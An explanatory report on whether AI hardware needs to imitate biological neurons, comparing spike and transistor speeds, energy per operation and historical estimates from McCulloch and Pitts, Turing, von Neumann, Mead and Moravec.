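# Whether AI hardware must copy biological neurons, and how much faster electronic circuits are

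## How neurons and transistors work, and what copying a neuron could mean

The brain and the computers that run artificial intelligence both work by passing signals among very large numbers of small parts. The brain's parts are neurons, living cells that signal with charged atoms and chemicals, and a computer's are transistors, electrical switches in silicon. Since the 1940s engineers and neuroscientists have disagreed about how closely a machine must resemble a brain to do the same work. Some hold that neurons are slow, that much of their activity goes toward keeping them alive, and that electronics can do the same job far faster without copying them. Others point to the brain's power use, about 20 watts, and regard the neuron as a design worth imitating. Engineers who take the second view build neuromorphic hardware, chips that copy some feature of neurons. Ordinary AI chips, such as graphics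 processors, multiply large tables of numbers and are not designed to copy neurons.

### One signal through a neuron

A neuron has a cell body, branching fibres that receive signals, and one long output fibre, the axon. A thin membrane encloses all of it. Protein pumps in the membrane use energy to push sodium ions (charged atoms) out of the cell and pull potassium ions in, which maintains a voltage across the membrane. *Neuronal Dynamics*, a textbook by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, gives the voltage inside a resting neuron as about −65 millivolts relative to the outside.

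A signal starts when input from other cells raises a neuron's voltage to a threshold 20 to 30 millivolts above rest. This opens protein pores in the membrane called channels, which let sodium in, raising the voltage further and opening more channels. Then the sodium channels shut, potassium flows out and the voltage drops back. This pulse, called a spike, is about 100 millivolts high and lasts 1 to 2 milliseconds. A neuron's spikes all look alike, so their number and timing carry the information, not their shape.

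A neuron cannot fire again during a spike or immediately after it, which limits its firing rate. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, measured this limit in slices of human brain tissue that surgeons had removed from 24 patients, most of them with epilepsy. They picked the fastest-firing type of cell in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and injected more and more current until the spikes shrank. The 92 human cells averaged 338 spikes a second over half a second, or 453 a second when calculated from only the shortest gap between two spikes. The fastest cell reached 856 by that looser measure.

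Neurons ordinarily fire far more slowly. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that recordings in living animals mostly fall between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second. He estimated an average of 0.1 to 1, partly because the brain's energy supply could not sustain much more. Electrodes probably overstate the rate, since they detect active cells more easily than quiet ones. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (2026), which describes a detailed computer model of a patch of cortex, estimates that they overstate it roughly threefold.

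The spike then travels down the axon. Charge leaks out along the way, so each stretch of membrane has to regenerate the spike, unlike current in a wire. Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick (2001), in *Neuroscience*, give speeds of about 0.5 to 10 metres a second for bare axons. Many longer axons are wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulator with gaps at intervals. The membrane regenerates the spike only at the gaps, and current flows quickly through the insulated stretches between them, so myelinated axons reach up to 150 metres a second. A signal takes a tenth of a second to cross 10 centimetres of brain at 1 metre a second, and less than a millisecond at 150.

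The axon ends at a synapse, the junction with the next cell. The arriving spike opens calcium channels, and calcium triggers the release of a chemical transmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and opens channels in the next cell. At the junction between nerve and muscle, at room temperature, release begins 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds after the peak of the spike, according to *Presynaptic Acetylcholine Receptors Modulate the Time Course of Action Potential-Evoked Acetylcholine Quanta*.

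Very little of the delay at a synapse comes from crossing the gap, which is some 20 billionths of a metre wide. A small molecule diffuses that far in about a microsecond. Most of the delay is the time proteins take to act. In *Timing constraints of action potential evoked Ca2+ current and transmitter release*, Chao and Yang (2019) imposed artificial spikes of many shapes on a large synapse in the hearing pathway of mice. When the voltage fell back quickly, calcium began to enter within about 0.2 milliseconds of the spike's end, however long the voltage had taken to rise. When the voltage fell more slowly, calcium began to enter earlier. The synapse's natural spikes last about 0.2 milliseconds, according to *Cellular and synaptic specializations for sub-millisecond precision in the mammalian auditory brainstem*. It is one of the fastest synapses in the mammalian brain, so it shows roughly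 how fast the chemistry can go.

The receiving neuron adds up what arrives. One input typically shifts its voltage by about 1 millivolt, and Gerstner and colleagues reckon that 20 to 50 must arrive within a short window to trigger a spike. The window is short because the membrane leaks. The simplest standard model, the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, describes this in one line:

τ · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R · I(t)

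Here u is the membrane voltage, u_rest its resting value, I the incoming current and R the membrane's resistance. The time constant τ determines how quickly the voltage returns to rest; Wang and colleagues measured about 10 milliseconds in their human cells. When u reaches the threshold, the model emits a spike and resets u. The model leaves out ions, channels and transmitter.

In one step in the brain, a spike takes up to 2 milliseconds to travel along a millimetre of thin axon, the synapse adds about half a millisecond, and the next cell may take up to 10 milliseconds more to gather its inputs.

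### One signal through a chip

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. A voltage on its control terminal, the gate, draws electrons into a thin layer of silicon, which connects two other terminals. Removing the voltage breaks the connection. Switching a transistor means charging or discharging a tiny capacitor, which takes a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second) in a modern chip.

Engineers combine transistors into logic circuits, and logic circuits into adders and multipliers. A shared timing signal, the clock, makes the circuits step forward together, and the number of steps per second is the clock rate. AI chips run at about a billion steps per second, or one per nanosecond. That is hundreds of times slower than a single transistor can switch, because each step has to leave time for dozens of transistors to switch one after another. Heat also limits the clock rate, since a transistor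 turns a little electrical energy into heat each time it switches.

When a transistor raises the voltage at one end of a wire, the electrons in the wire barely move, but the change in the electric field travels along it much faster. On a circuit board, the change travels at about half the speed of light. The thin wires inside a chip have much more resistance, and signals in them travel at roughly 10 million metres a second, provided that designers insert amplifying transistors at intervals. Myelin and the gaps in it solve the same problem in an axon.

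The axon is so much slower because each new stretch of its membrane has to be charged through the salty fluid inside, which resists current tens of millions of times more strongly than copper does. The signal also has to wait for channel proteins to change shape, which takes a good part of a millisecond. In KDnuggets' *Machine Learning Is Not Like Your Brain Part One*, Charles Simon, who heads the software company FutureAI, gives the usual explanation that neurons have to transport ions, which are slow. This is partly right, since an electric field moves an electron through silicon roughly a million times as fast as it moves a sodium ion through water. But the ions of a spike cross a membrane only a few billionths of a metre thick and do not travel the length of the axon.

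### Three meanings of "fast"

Simon puts the top firing rate of neurons at 250 a second, which is lower than Wang and colleagues measured, and concludes that transistors are "many millions of times faster". Whether that is true depends on which quantities one compares. The electronic figures below are round numbers, and the ratios come from dividing one figure by another.

| What is compared | Neurons | Electronics | Ratio |
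|---|---|---|---|
| Length of one switching event | spike, 1–2 milliseconds | transistor, a few picoseconds | hundreds of millions |
| Top repetition rate | 338–453 spikes a second | clock, 1 billion steps a second | 2 to 3 million |
| Average repetition rate | 0.1–1 spike a second | clock, 1 billion steps a second | 1 to 10 billion |
| Signal speed, bare axon | 0.5–10 metres a second | wire on a chip, 10 million metres a second | 1 to 20 million |
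| Signal speed, best myelinated axon | 150 metres a second | wire on a chip, 10 million metres a second | about 70,000 |
| Total operations | whole brain, 10¹³–10¹⁵ a second | one AI chip of 2017, 10¹⁴ a second | 0.1 to 10 |

Most rows compare device speed, how quickly a single part acts, and there electronics is faster by a factor of between tens of thousands and billions. The last row compares throughput, the total work done per second across all parts. Carlsmith estimates the brain's throughput by multiplying 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 spike a second. Each arrival of a spike at a synapse is one synaptic operation, which his simplest model treats as equal to one arithmetic operation on a chip. By that estimate, a single Nvidia V100 chip is already in the brain's range, but it has no million-fold lead. The brain makes up for slow parts by having an enormous number of them working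 at once, whereas the V100 does only about 100,000 operations per clock tick and relies on its fast clock.

Serial speed is how fast a system completes steps that each need the result of the one before. It determines how long anyone waits for an answer. In the brain, each step takes milliseconds. Simon assumes that a neuron needs ten spikes to express a value, at 4 milliseconds each, and calculates that a signal takes nearly half a second to pass through ten layers. The assumption is doubtful because the timing of a single spike can also carry information, and without it the delay falls to about a tenth of a second. A chip finishes one addition in a few nanoseconds, but an addition is a much smaller step than computing a layer of neurons. To compute one layer of a large artificial network, a chip has to fetch millions or billions of numbers from memory, which takes thousands of clock cycles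 or more. The serial speed of such a machine has to be timed directly because it can't be worked out from the clock rate or the throughput.

### Watts and joules

A watt is one joule of energy per second, so dividing a machine's power by its operations per second gives its energy per operation. The V100 draws about 300 watts at full load and performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, so it uses about 3 picojoules per operation, and newer chips use less than 1. The brain's 20 watts, divided by Carlsmith's range for synaptic operations per second, gives between 0.02 and 2 picojoules. The comparison is loose because the brain's figure includes the energy it uses to stay alive, while the chip's leaves out cooling and applies only if no circuit sits idle.

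On a chip, much of the energy goes into moving numbers. Charging a wire takes C·V², its capacitance times the square of the voltage, and at typical values one bit takes about a tenth of a picojoule for each millimetre it travels. Sending a 32-bit number a few millimetres can therefore take more energy than the arithmetic done on it. A synapse, by contrast, stores its strength where it uses it. Some engineers want to place memory beside computation, as neurons do, more because of this difference than because neurons spike.

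### Degrees of copying

"Copying a neuron" can mean different things. The most literal approach uses the cells themselves. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (April 2025) describes how Mattia Gazzola's team at the University of Illinois attaches living neurons to artificial components. Such a machine has the neurons' abilities, but also their slowness and need for food.

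One step away from biology, circuits can reproduce the membrane voltage. A capacitor stands in for the membrane and transistors for the channels, and the circuit's voltage obeys an equation like the one above. A smaller capacitor or a larger current shortens τ, so an engineer can copy the neuron's behaviour without being limited to its millisecond timescale.

Other chips are wholly digital, storing each neuron's voltage as a number and sending a message only when it crosses the threshold. An artificial network whose units communicate in this way is called a spiking neural network. It needs little computation when its units are silent. By Carlsmith's figures, a simulation that updated every synapse in the brain once a millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, a thousand to ten thousand times as many as one that updated a synapse only when a spike arrived.

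Most of today's AI copies much less of the neuron. Each unit in an ordinary artificial network multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The unit has no spikes or membrane, and time plays no part in its calculation. Mitchell Ostrow, a graduate student in computational neuroscience at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that such a network is "basically just linear algebra", with some nonlinear steps added. The remaining resemblance to neurons is in the software, since the chip does the same kind of multiplication for video games.

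Finally, a machine may do a task by a method completely unlike the brain's, as a pocket calculator does long division. Carlsmith compares the general case to building a bridge. Someone who counts the bricks in an old bridge learns that this many are enough, but not the minimum needed.

The choice of how much detail to copy also affects how much computing power a simulation needs. Carlsmith cites very rough estimates that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made in 2008 for simulating a brain: 10¹⁵ operations a second if one models only the average activity of groups of neurons, 10¹⁸ for individual spiking cells, and 10⁴³ for single molecules.

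### The argument

The case against copying, in the form that this report examines, has three premises.

1. A neuron is a living cell and spends most of its resources on staying alive.
2. Electronic circuits are millions of times faster than neurons.
3. A machine can do the brain's work without reproducing the way neurons do it.

Conclusion: builders of intelligent machines need not copy neurons, and machines that do not copy them can do the brain's work far faster.

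The first premise gives weaker support than it seems to, because the share of energy a cell uses for upkeep doesn't determine how hard its computation is to match or replace. Whether the premise is true also depends on what counts as upkeep. Neuroscientists distinguish housekeeping energy, used for such things as making proteins and fats, from signalling energy, used for sending and receiving signals and staying ready to do so. The pumps that hold the resting voltage count as signalling, though they might be mistaken for upkeep.

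The second premise, that electronic circuits are faster than biological neurons, holds for individual devices but not for total throughput, at least when one chip is compared with one brain. For the conclusion to follow, the premise must hold for serial speed on brain-scale tasks.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the third. Carlsmith accepts something like it, reasoning that a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that got those signals right could leave out the rest. Critics reply that nobody yet knows how much of the cell shapes its signals. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who leads a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, expects that more biological detail would help artificial networks reason, but adds that the detail requires computing power and energy.

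Someone who accepts all three premises may still want to copy neurons, because doing so may use less energy even if it is unnecessary. Ramaswamy told Quanta Magazine that no artificial network could ever run on 20 watts. In the same article, Leo Kozachkov of IBM Research cautioned that researchers have not agreed on what to compare, since it is unclear whether the brain's energy use should include a lifetime of learning, or the hundreds of millions of years of evolution before it.

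## 1943 to 1990: the first comparisons of brains and computers, and the first chips modelled on neurons

### The neuron as a logical switch

The oldest argument for leaving out the cell's chemistry comes from logic. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), Warren McCulloch, a psychiatrist who studied the nervous system, and the logician Walter Pitts reduced the neuron to five rules. A neuron either fires or stays silent. It fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active at about the same moment. The only significant delay is at the synapse. A single active inhibitory synapse stops the neuron from firing. The wiring never changes.

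In modern notation the rule for firing is:

y(t) = 1 if n₁ · x₁(t−1) + n₂ · x₂(t−1) + … ≥ θ, and otherwise 0

Here x is 1 if an input fired one step earlier and 0 if it did not, n is the number of synapses that input makes on the neuron, and θ is the threshold. One step of t lasts one synaptic delay, a little over half a millisecond. An active inhibitory input sets y to 0 regardless of the sum.

With a threshold of 2 and one synapse from each of two inputs, the unit works as an AND gate, a circuit that responds only when both inputs are on:

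| First input | Second input | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If each input makes two synapses instead of one, either input alone reaches the threshold and the same unit becomes an OR gate. An inhibitory synapse provides NOT. McCulloch and Pitts proved that every net of such units without loops is equivalent to a logical expression, and that they could build a net for any such expression that is false when all its inputs are silent.

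Their worked example was an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin only for a moment, but cold if it stays there. They reproduced this with two receptors and four other neurons. The "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor has been active for two steps in a row, and the "heat" neuron fires if the cold receptor was active at one step and silent at the next.

Real neurons don't follow some of the rules, since their thresholds rise after a burst of firing and their connections change as an animal learns. McCulloch and Pitts showed that fixed units, wired differently, can give the same results as such neurons, "although perhaps not in the same time". They did not claim that living cells work this way. They attributed fatigue in those cells to continuous electrical and chemical changes, and learning to some lasting change that survives sleep and coma.

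The proof was the first formal support for the claim that a machine can do what the brain does without working the way neurons do, but it applies only to neurons that already behave much like on-off counters. The substitute for learning is also awkward, because the designer has to wire in a loop beforehand for every connection that might later change. The rule about delays looks doubtful too. McCulloch and Pitts reasoned that travel time hardly matters because long axons are thick and fast, while thin, slow ones are short. Yet a spike can take 2 milliseconds to cover a millimetre of thin axon, about four times the delay at the synapse.

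The units in today's artificial networks descend from this one, but they use adjustable weights instead of a count of synapses and a smoother function instead of an abrupt threshold.

### Turing on electricity

By 1950 several electronic computers were running, and people thought it important that brains and computers both use electricity. The British mathematician Alan Turing called this a superstition in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). His counterexample was the Analytical Engine, which Charles Babbage planned in the 1830s and never finished. It would have used wheels and cards instead of electricity and still been a digital computer in the full sense.

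The argument rests on a property that Turing called universality. A digital computer jumps between definite states, and a table of rules fixes which state comes next. Any other digital computer can store that table and follow it, so with enough storage and time, each can do whatever the other does. A machine of brass wheels can therefore compute everything that an electronic one can, and Turing concluded that electricity "cannot be of theoretical importance". Brains and computers both use electricity because both need fast signals. He added that chemistry matters at least as much in nerves, and that some computers of his day stored their data as sound. He thought anyone looking for a real likeness between brains and computers should look for "mathematical analogies of function".

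Turing also answered the objection, still raised today, that neurons are not purely on-off devices and that a small error in the size of an incoming impulse may make a large difference to what the cell does next. He accepted this and compared the brain with a differential analyser, a machine that calculates with continuously varying quantities. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answer when asked for the value of π, but it could choose among values such as 3.12, 3.13 and 3.14 with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would struggle to tell the two machines apart. This reply works for a test of conversation, where the right sort of answer is enough, but it doesn't establish how closely a machine has to imitate a neuron to produce one.

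Universality does not account for speed, so Turing dealt with speed separately. He wrote that the parts of 1950 computers that correspond to nerve cells worked "about a thousand times faster" than nerve cells, which left a "margin of safety" for losses of speed elsewhere. McCulloch also wrote that nerve cells were about a thousand times slower than vacuum tubes, the glass switches that computers used before transistors, but faster than electromagnetic relays. He noted that nerve cells use far less energy, and that they usually average about 20 pulses a second, although they can conduct 200.

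An electronic part a thousand times faster than a neuron could take turns doing the work of a thousand neurons, but the brain has billions, so a machine that does one thing at a time quickly loses its speed advantage. Turing, however, did not propose to imitate the brain cell by cell. He guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to hold a conversation, and he thought writing the program would be the hard part. He estimated that about sixty people working at his own pace might finish it in fifty years.

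### Von Neumann's comparison

John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician, took the comparison much further. In 1945 he had used the logical notation of McCulloch and Pitts to describe the design of an early stored-program computer. Ten years later he began writing lectures on brains and computers for Yale University. Cancer stopped him from finishing or delivering them, and the text appeared in 1958, a year after his death, as *The Computer and the Brain*.

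He compared the neuron part by part with the vacuum tube and the transistor, which was then new. He measured speed by the time before a part can act again, rather than by the delay at the synapse, which takes only one or two per cent of a neuron's cycle. He estimated that the brain uses about 10 watts and has about 10 billion neurons, and divided the first figure by the second to get the power used per neuron.

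| | Neuron | Tube or transistor | Which leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before it can act again | about 15 milliseconds | 0.1 to 1 microsecond | electronics, by 10⁴ to 10⁵ |
| Volume per part | 10⁻⁷ cubic centimetres | 10 to 100 cubic centimetres | neurons, by 10⁸ to 10⁹ |
| Power per part | 10⁻⁹ watts | 0.1 watts (transistor), 5 to 10 watts (tube) | neurons, by 10⁸ to 10⁹ |

Electronic parts were faster than neurons, but neurons were smaller and used less power. Von Neumann concluded that, for the same volume or power, the brain's parts could perform about 10,000 times as many actions per second as artificial ones. His figures come to about 15 picojoules per action for a neuron and 10,000 to 100,000 for a transistor.

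*Von Neumann on the brain* (2015), a philosopher's summary, gives different numbers, with 5 milliseconds for a neuron, 1 microsecond for an electronic part, and an energy ratio of 100,000. Its energy figure for the electronic part, 100 ergs (10⁻⁵ joules), is what a 10-watt tube uses in a microsecond, so much of the difference comes from comparing the brain with a tube instead of a transistor.

Newer figures for two of his inputs would make the brain compare better with computers. He allowed a neuron 15 milliseconds to recover fully, though he noted that a strong stimulus could make it fire again after about 5. The human neurons that Wang and colleagues measured can fire again after 2 or 3. He also suspected that the proper unit was the synapse and not the cell, which he thought might raise the brain's count of parts by a factor of 10 to 100. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would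 raise it by a factor of at least 10,000.

Von Neumann inferred from these figures that a system built from small, slow parts that use little energy works best with many of them running at once, while one built from large, fast parts that use more energy works best with a few performing operations in sequence. He therefore expected large brains to be highly parallel and large computers to be mostly serial.

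He warned that the two designs are not interchangeable. Some steps need the result of an earlier step, so adding parts cannot let a machine do them at the same time. A machine that does a parallel job in sequence has to store intermediate results until it needs them, so he expected computers to need more memory than brains for the same work. This arrangement accounts for much of the energy that modern chips spend moving numbers.

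Von Neumann's second argument concerned precision. Nerves often signal the strength of a stimulus by how often they fire, typically 50 to 200 times a second, and this code can carry a number to only two or three decimal places. Computers of the time worked to ten or twelve, because small errors grow as one calculation feeds into the next. If the brain works so coarsely and still gets sensible answers, it can't be running long chains of calculation. Von Neumann called the length of such a chain its logical depth, and gave the retina as an example of a shallow one, because it reorganises an image through only three successive synapses. The brain's code is less precise than a computer's but more reliable, since losing a spike changes a firing rate only slightly, while losing a digit can change a number completely.

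### The 100-step rule

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used simple arithmetic to estimate how shallow the brain is. A neuron needs a few milliseconds, say 5, to collect its inputs, fire and affect the next cell. A person can recognise something and respond in about half a second. Dividing 500 milliseconds by 5 gives 100, so the brain must do this with a chain of no more than about 100 neurons, each waiting for the one before.

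The number of steps is approximate. A step of 3 milliseconds would allow about 170 steps, while the slowest steps, in which a cell takes 10 milliseconds to gather its inputs, would allow about 40. *Brain Computation*, an undated draft of a textbook chapter, gives a tighter limit. It uses behavioural experiments in which the essential computation takes 200 to 300 milliseconds, and an average firing rate of 10 spikes a second, so each neuron would fire only two or three times. At Carlsmith's lower average of 0.1 to 1 spike a second, most neurons would not fire at all in that time.

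Neurons are too slow for the brain to work like an ordinary program, which examines one item after another. In an example from *Brain Computation*, a million cells carry an image from the eye. Checking them one at a time, at 10 a second, would take 100,000 seconds, more than a day. Even the best general method of sorting a list needs more steps than there are items in the list. *Brain Computation* proposes that the brain has worked out most of its answers beforehand and looks them up, using the 10,000 or so connections that each neuron makes.

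The rule limits only the number of steps in sequence. Many neurons can work at once, and by Carlsmith's figures the brain performs between 5 trillion and 500 trillion synaptic operations in half a second. The rule also applies only to a single quick response, since someone who thinks for a minute has time for 12,000 steps. Each step may itself be complex. *Brain Computation* compares a neuron to a specialised microprocessor, and if that is right, a hundred neuron steps could contain many more elementary ones.

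The hundred-step limit does not apply to machines. A chip running at a billion cycles per second has 500 million steps in the same half second, and could use a much longer chain if that were more efficient. But if it performed the brain's synaptic operations one per clock step, it would need between an hour and a half and six days to get through half a second of the brain's activity. It therefore also has to work in parallel, or use a method that needs far fewer operations. The 100-step rule does not show whether such a method exists.

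### Mead's case for imitation

In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), Carver Mead rejected the view that the nervous system is a poor computer because its parts are slow, and called it a myth that it is ineffective because it "is built out of slimy stuff" and "uses ions instead of electrons". Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology who had spent years working out how small transistors could get, judged computers by their energy use. He thought energy had always determined the cost of computing, through the power supplies, fans and boxes needed by a machine that uses a lot of power.

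In "Neuromorphic Electronic Systems" (1990), Carver Mead estimated that a microprocessor of the time did about 10 million operations a second on 1 watt, or 10⁻⁷ joules per operation. For the brain, he multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 spikes a second to get 10¹⁶ operations a second. Dividing the brain's power of a few watts by that rate gave about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation.

| What does the work | Energy per operation, in joules |
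|---|---|
| Whole computer of 1990 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Its microprocessor alone | 10⁻⁷ |
| Best digital chip he could foresee | 10⁻⁹ |
| Charging the gate of one transistor | 10⁻¹³ |
| Brain, one synaptic operation | 10⁻¹⁶ |

By these figures, the brain was a billion times more energy-efficient than the chips of the day and ten million times more efficient than the best digital chips projected for the future. A machine built from those future chips would need 10 megawatts to match the processing rate of one brain.

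In the row for a single transistor, charging a gate took a million times less energy than a digital operation, so the transistor was not the source of the inefficiency. Mead traced the loss to two causes. Most of the charge went into wires rather than gates, which raised energy use by a factor of about 100. A digital chip also switched about 10,000 transistors to perform one operation, because its designers used each transistor only as a 1 or a 0 and then rebuilt multiplication out of logic gates. Keeping data close to where the chip uses it would remove the first factor, in digital or analogue designs. To remove the second, he wanted to use the physics of the transistor to do the calculation.

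Both figures in Mead's comparison now look too favourable to the brain. Carlsmith puts a synaptic operation at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2 × 10⁻¹² joules, at least 200 times Mead's figure. Digital chips went far beyond the limit Mead foresaw, because engineers kept shrinking transistors past the tenth of a micrometre at which he expected them to stop working. The V100 uses about 3 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation, some 300 times less than his best case. According to Stanford's *Our Technology*, Mead's forecast of a ten-million-fold gap came true, but it compares the activation of a synapse with a computer instruction, which involves much more than a multiplication. A multiplication on the V100 uses 1.5 to 150 times as much energy as a synaptic operation in Carlsmith's range.

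### Why a transistor can behave like a membrane

A transistor has a threshold of its own, the gate voltage at which the conducting layer of electrons properly forms. Digital designers treat a transistor below that voltage as off, but a tiny current still flows. To cross from one terminal to the other, an electron must get over an energy barrier. Heat gives electrons a spread of energies in which high energies are exponentially rare (physicists call this the Boltzmann distribution), so only a few have enough. Raising the gate voltage lowers the barrier in proportion, and each equal step in voltage multiplies the current by the same factor:

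I = I₀ · exp(κ · V_g / U_T)

V_g is the gate voltage, and I₀ is a constant of the transistor. U_T, the thermal voltage, is about 25 millivolts at room temperature, and κ, typically about 0.7, is the share of the gate voltage that reaches the barrier. With these values, raising the gate voltage by 82 millivolts multiplies the current by ten.

A channel in a nerve membrane has a charged part that shifts when the channel opens. The voltage across the membrane changes how much energy the shift takes, and the same distribution determines how many channels in a large population are open at any moment. While only a few are open, the open fraction is approximately:

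exp(z · (V − V_½) / U_T)

V is the membrane voltage, V_½ the voltage at which half the channels are open, and z the number of charges that shift. Because several charges shift, the curve rises more steeply than a transistor's, but it has the same form. Mead plotted measured currents from membranes, synapses and transistors side by side to show this. The similarity also showed that nerves use channels in large populations, much as a transistor uses electrons, so their efficiency does not come from working with single molecules, as some had suspected.

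Circuits built this way can add without separate adding circuits, because currents that flow into one wire sum, and a capacitor accumulates them over time, as a membrane does. But the exponential law magnifies small differences between transistors. By the formula above, a difference of 10 millivolts in threshold changes the current by about 30 per cent. Such small currents also take longer to charge a wire, so the circuits lose much of the speed of electronics.

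### The silicon retina

The demonstration was a chip that Misha Mahowald designed in Mead's laboratory. It copies the first stage of processing in the eye, just behind the light-sensitive cells, where cells compare the light at each point with the average around it. The physicist Ernst Mach described this comparison in 1868, long before anyone could trace the cells that perform it.

Each pixel has a light sensor and is connected through resistors to its six neighbours. The resistors form a sheet in which the voltage at any point is an average of the nearby sensors' voltages, weighted towards the nearest. The pixel's output is the difference between its own sensor's voltage and the sheet's voltage at that point. The sensor uses the transistor's exponential law in reverse, so its voltage rises with the logarithm of the light, and doubling the light adds the same amount whether the scene is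 dim or bright.

If the light doubles halfway along a row of pixels, raising their output by d, then subtracting the average of its two neighbours from each pixel gives zero along both even stretches, −d/2 just before the step and +d/2 just after it. The chip's output therefore marks the edge and ignores the overall brightness, and the chip is subject to some of the same illusions as human eyes. Movement also stands out because the chip averages over time as well as space. Scientific American's *Neuroelectronics Make Smarter Computer Chips* explains that picking out the edges of moving objects reduces the data that later stages have to handle.

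Mead wanted the circuit to work on the same timescale as events in the world, and his team set that timescale by adjusting a voltage. A faster circuit would have averaged over too short a time to be useful.

Mismatched transistors were the main problem. They made every pixel slightly different, so the first version of the retina chip produced a fixed random pattern under uniform light. The biological retina has the same problem and corrects for it by adapting, so a later version did the same. Each pixel held charge on a gate sealed in glass, and ultraviolet light let the charge leak in whichever direction brought that pixel's output closer to the others'. Mead regarded this as a simple form of learning. He expected that chips able to correct for their own faults could eventually fill a whole silicon wafer, a size at which a single bad transistor would ruin a conventional design.

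Mead estimated that Mahowald's retina chip used 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation, 10,000 times less than a digital design in the same technology, but 100,000 times more than his figure for the brain. The comparison with the digital design is fairer because both used the same transistors. However, the retina chip's sheet of resistors did not perform countable operations, so Mead had to estimate how many a digital chip would need to produce the same result. The retina chip could also do only one job. The V100 uses less energy per operation than that chip did, and programmers can make it do almost anything, although an analogue retina made with modern transistors would use less energy than Mahowald's.

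The brain offered a lesson about wiring as well. Suppose each neuron occupies an area A that has to hold its own wire, of width W, and p(L) is the share of neurons whose wire has length L. Then:

A = ∫ W · L · p(L) dL

with the integral running from the shortest wire, of length 1, to the width of the whole sheet, L_max. If p(L) falls as 1/L², A grows only as the logarithm of L_max, and widening the sheet from a thousand units to a million merely doubles the area each neuron needs. If long wires were much more common than that, a large brain would be nearly all wire. Mead inferred that brains keep most connections short, and he showed that a solid block of neurons has to obey the same rule as a flat sheet. A chip designer can adopt the rule without copying anything else about neurons.

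### Two readings of one comparison

Von Neumann and Mead both found that the brain uses far less energy than electronics, but only von Neumann also estimated how much faster electronics are. Von Neumann put the brain's energy advantage at about ten thousand times and Mead at about a billion, mainly because they compared different things. Von Neumann compared one neuron with one transistor, while Mead compared one synapse with a complete digital operation, which involves thousands of transistors and their wiring. If one synapse is instead compared with one transistor, Mead's figures give the brain an advantage of about a thousand times.

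Von Neumann used the numbers to explain why brains and computers have different plans. He reasoned that the brain's slow but plentiful parts suit a design that does many operations at once in few steps, while a computer with fewer, faster parts should do more of its work in sequence and need not copy the brain's arrangement. He did look to the brain for ideas when designing machines, but he didn't propose building artificial neurons in his book, and he expected the brain's internal language to differ from ordinary mathematics. His inference that computers should work mostly in sequence weakened as their parts improved. Once transistors became small and cheap, engineers could use millions and then billions of them, and ordinary AI chips became highly parallel without copying neurons.

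Mead concluded that engineers had "something fundamental to learn from the brain". He wrote that electronics could reproduce anything the nervous system does once people understood the principles, and the silicon retina uses neither ions nor spikes. He wanted to copy the way the brain uses the natural behaviour of its components as the unit of calculation, because he believed that digital chips would soon run out of ways to save energy. Digital chips kept becoming more energy-efficient for much longer than he expected, but energy per computation was still the main theme of *Neuromorphic Engineering*, his review of the field decades later.

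## 1998 to 2014: the argument that neurons are slow and need not be copied

Mead argued for imitating neurons to save energy. In the late 1990s other writers instead asked how much computing a machine would need to do the brain's work by any method. They concluded that this would take far less computing than simulating every neuron, and that electronics could eventually do the work much faster than a brain.

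### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, looked for a part of the brain whose job engineers could already do. He chose the retina, which sends its results to the rest of the brain along about a million fibres. Each fibre signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. Robot vision programs make similar detections, so Moravec could count the computer instructions they used. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, multiplied up from there:

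| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Patches of the image that the retina handles | 1 million |
| Images it processes per second | 10 |
| Instructions a program needs for one detection | 100 |
| Instructions per second to match the retina | 1 billion |
| Size of the brain compared with the retina | 100,000 times |
| Instructions per second to match the brain | 100 trillion (10¹⁴) |

Moravec measured the retina by its output, so a program that detects the same edges and movements counts as a match even if nothing inside it resembles a retinal cell. Mahowald's silicon retina, by contrast, copied the layout of the tissue.

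Dividing 10¹⁴ instructions a second among 100 billion neurons gives 1,000 per neuron. Moravec thought this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which he said could fire up to 1,000 precisely timed spikes a second. His figure assumed efficient programs that each do the combined job of about 1,000 neurons with a million instructions a second.

In an essay for Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, he explained the tradeoff of working at this scale. Simulating every neuron would take more computing, "maybe a lot", because it rules out shortcuts that do the same job in fewer steps. But given good models of neurons and a wiring diagram of a brain, engineers could run the network without first working out what its functions are and how to program them.

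The weakest step is the last multiplication, which scales the estimate up to the whole brain. In the mid-1980s Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by size and got 10 trillion instructions a second, a tenth of his later figure, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. Both methods assume that the rest of the brain does about as much work per neuron, or per gram, as the visual system, but he admitted that most of the brain was still a mystery. Planning or conversation might need many more instructions per gram of brain than edge detection, or many fewer. Nobody could count them in 1998, because no program did those things as well as a person.

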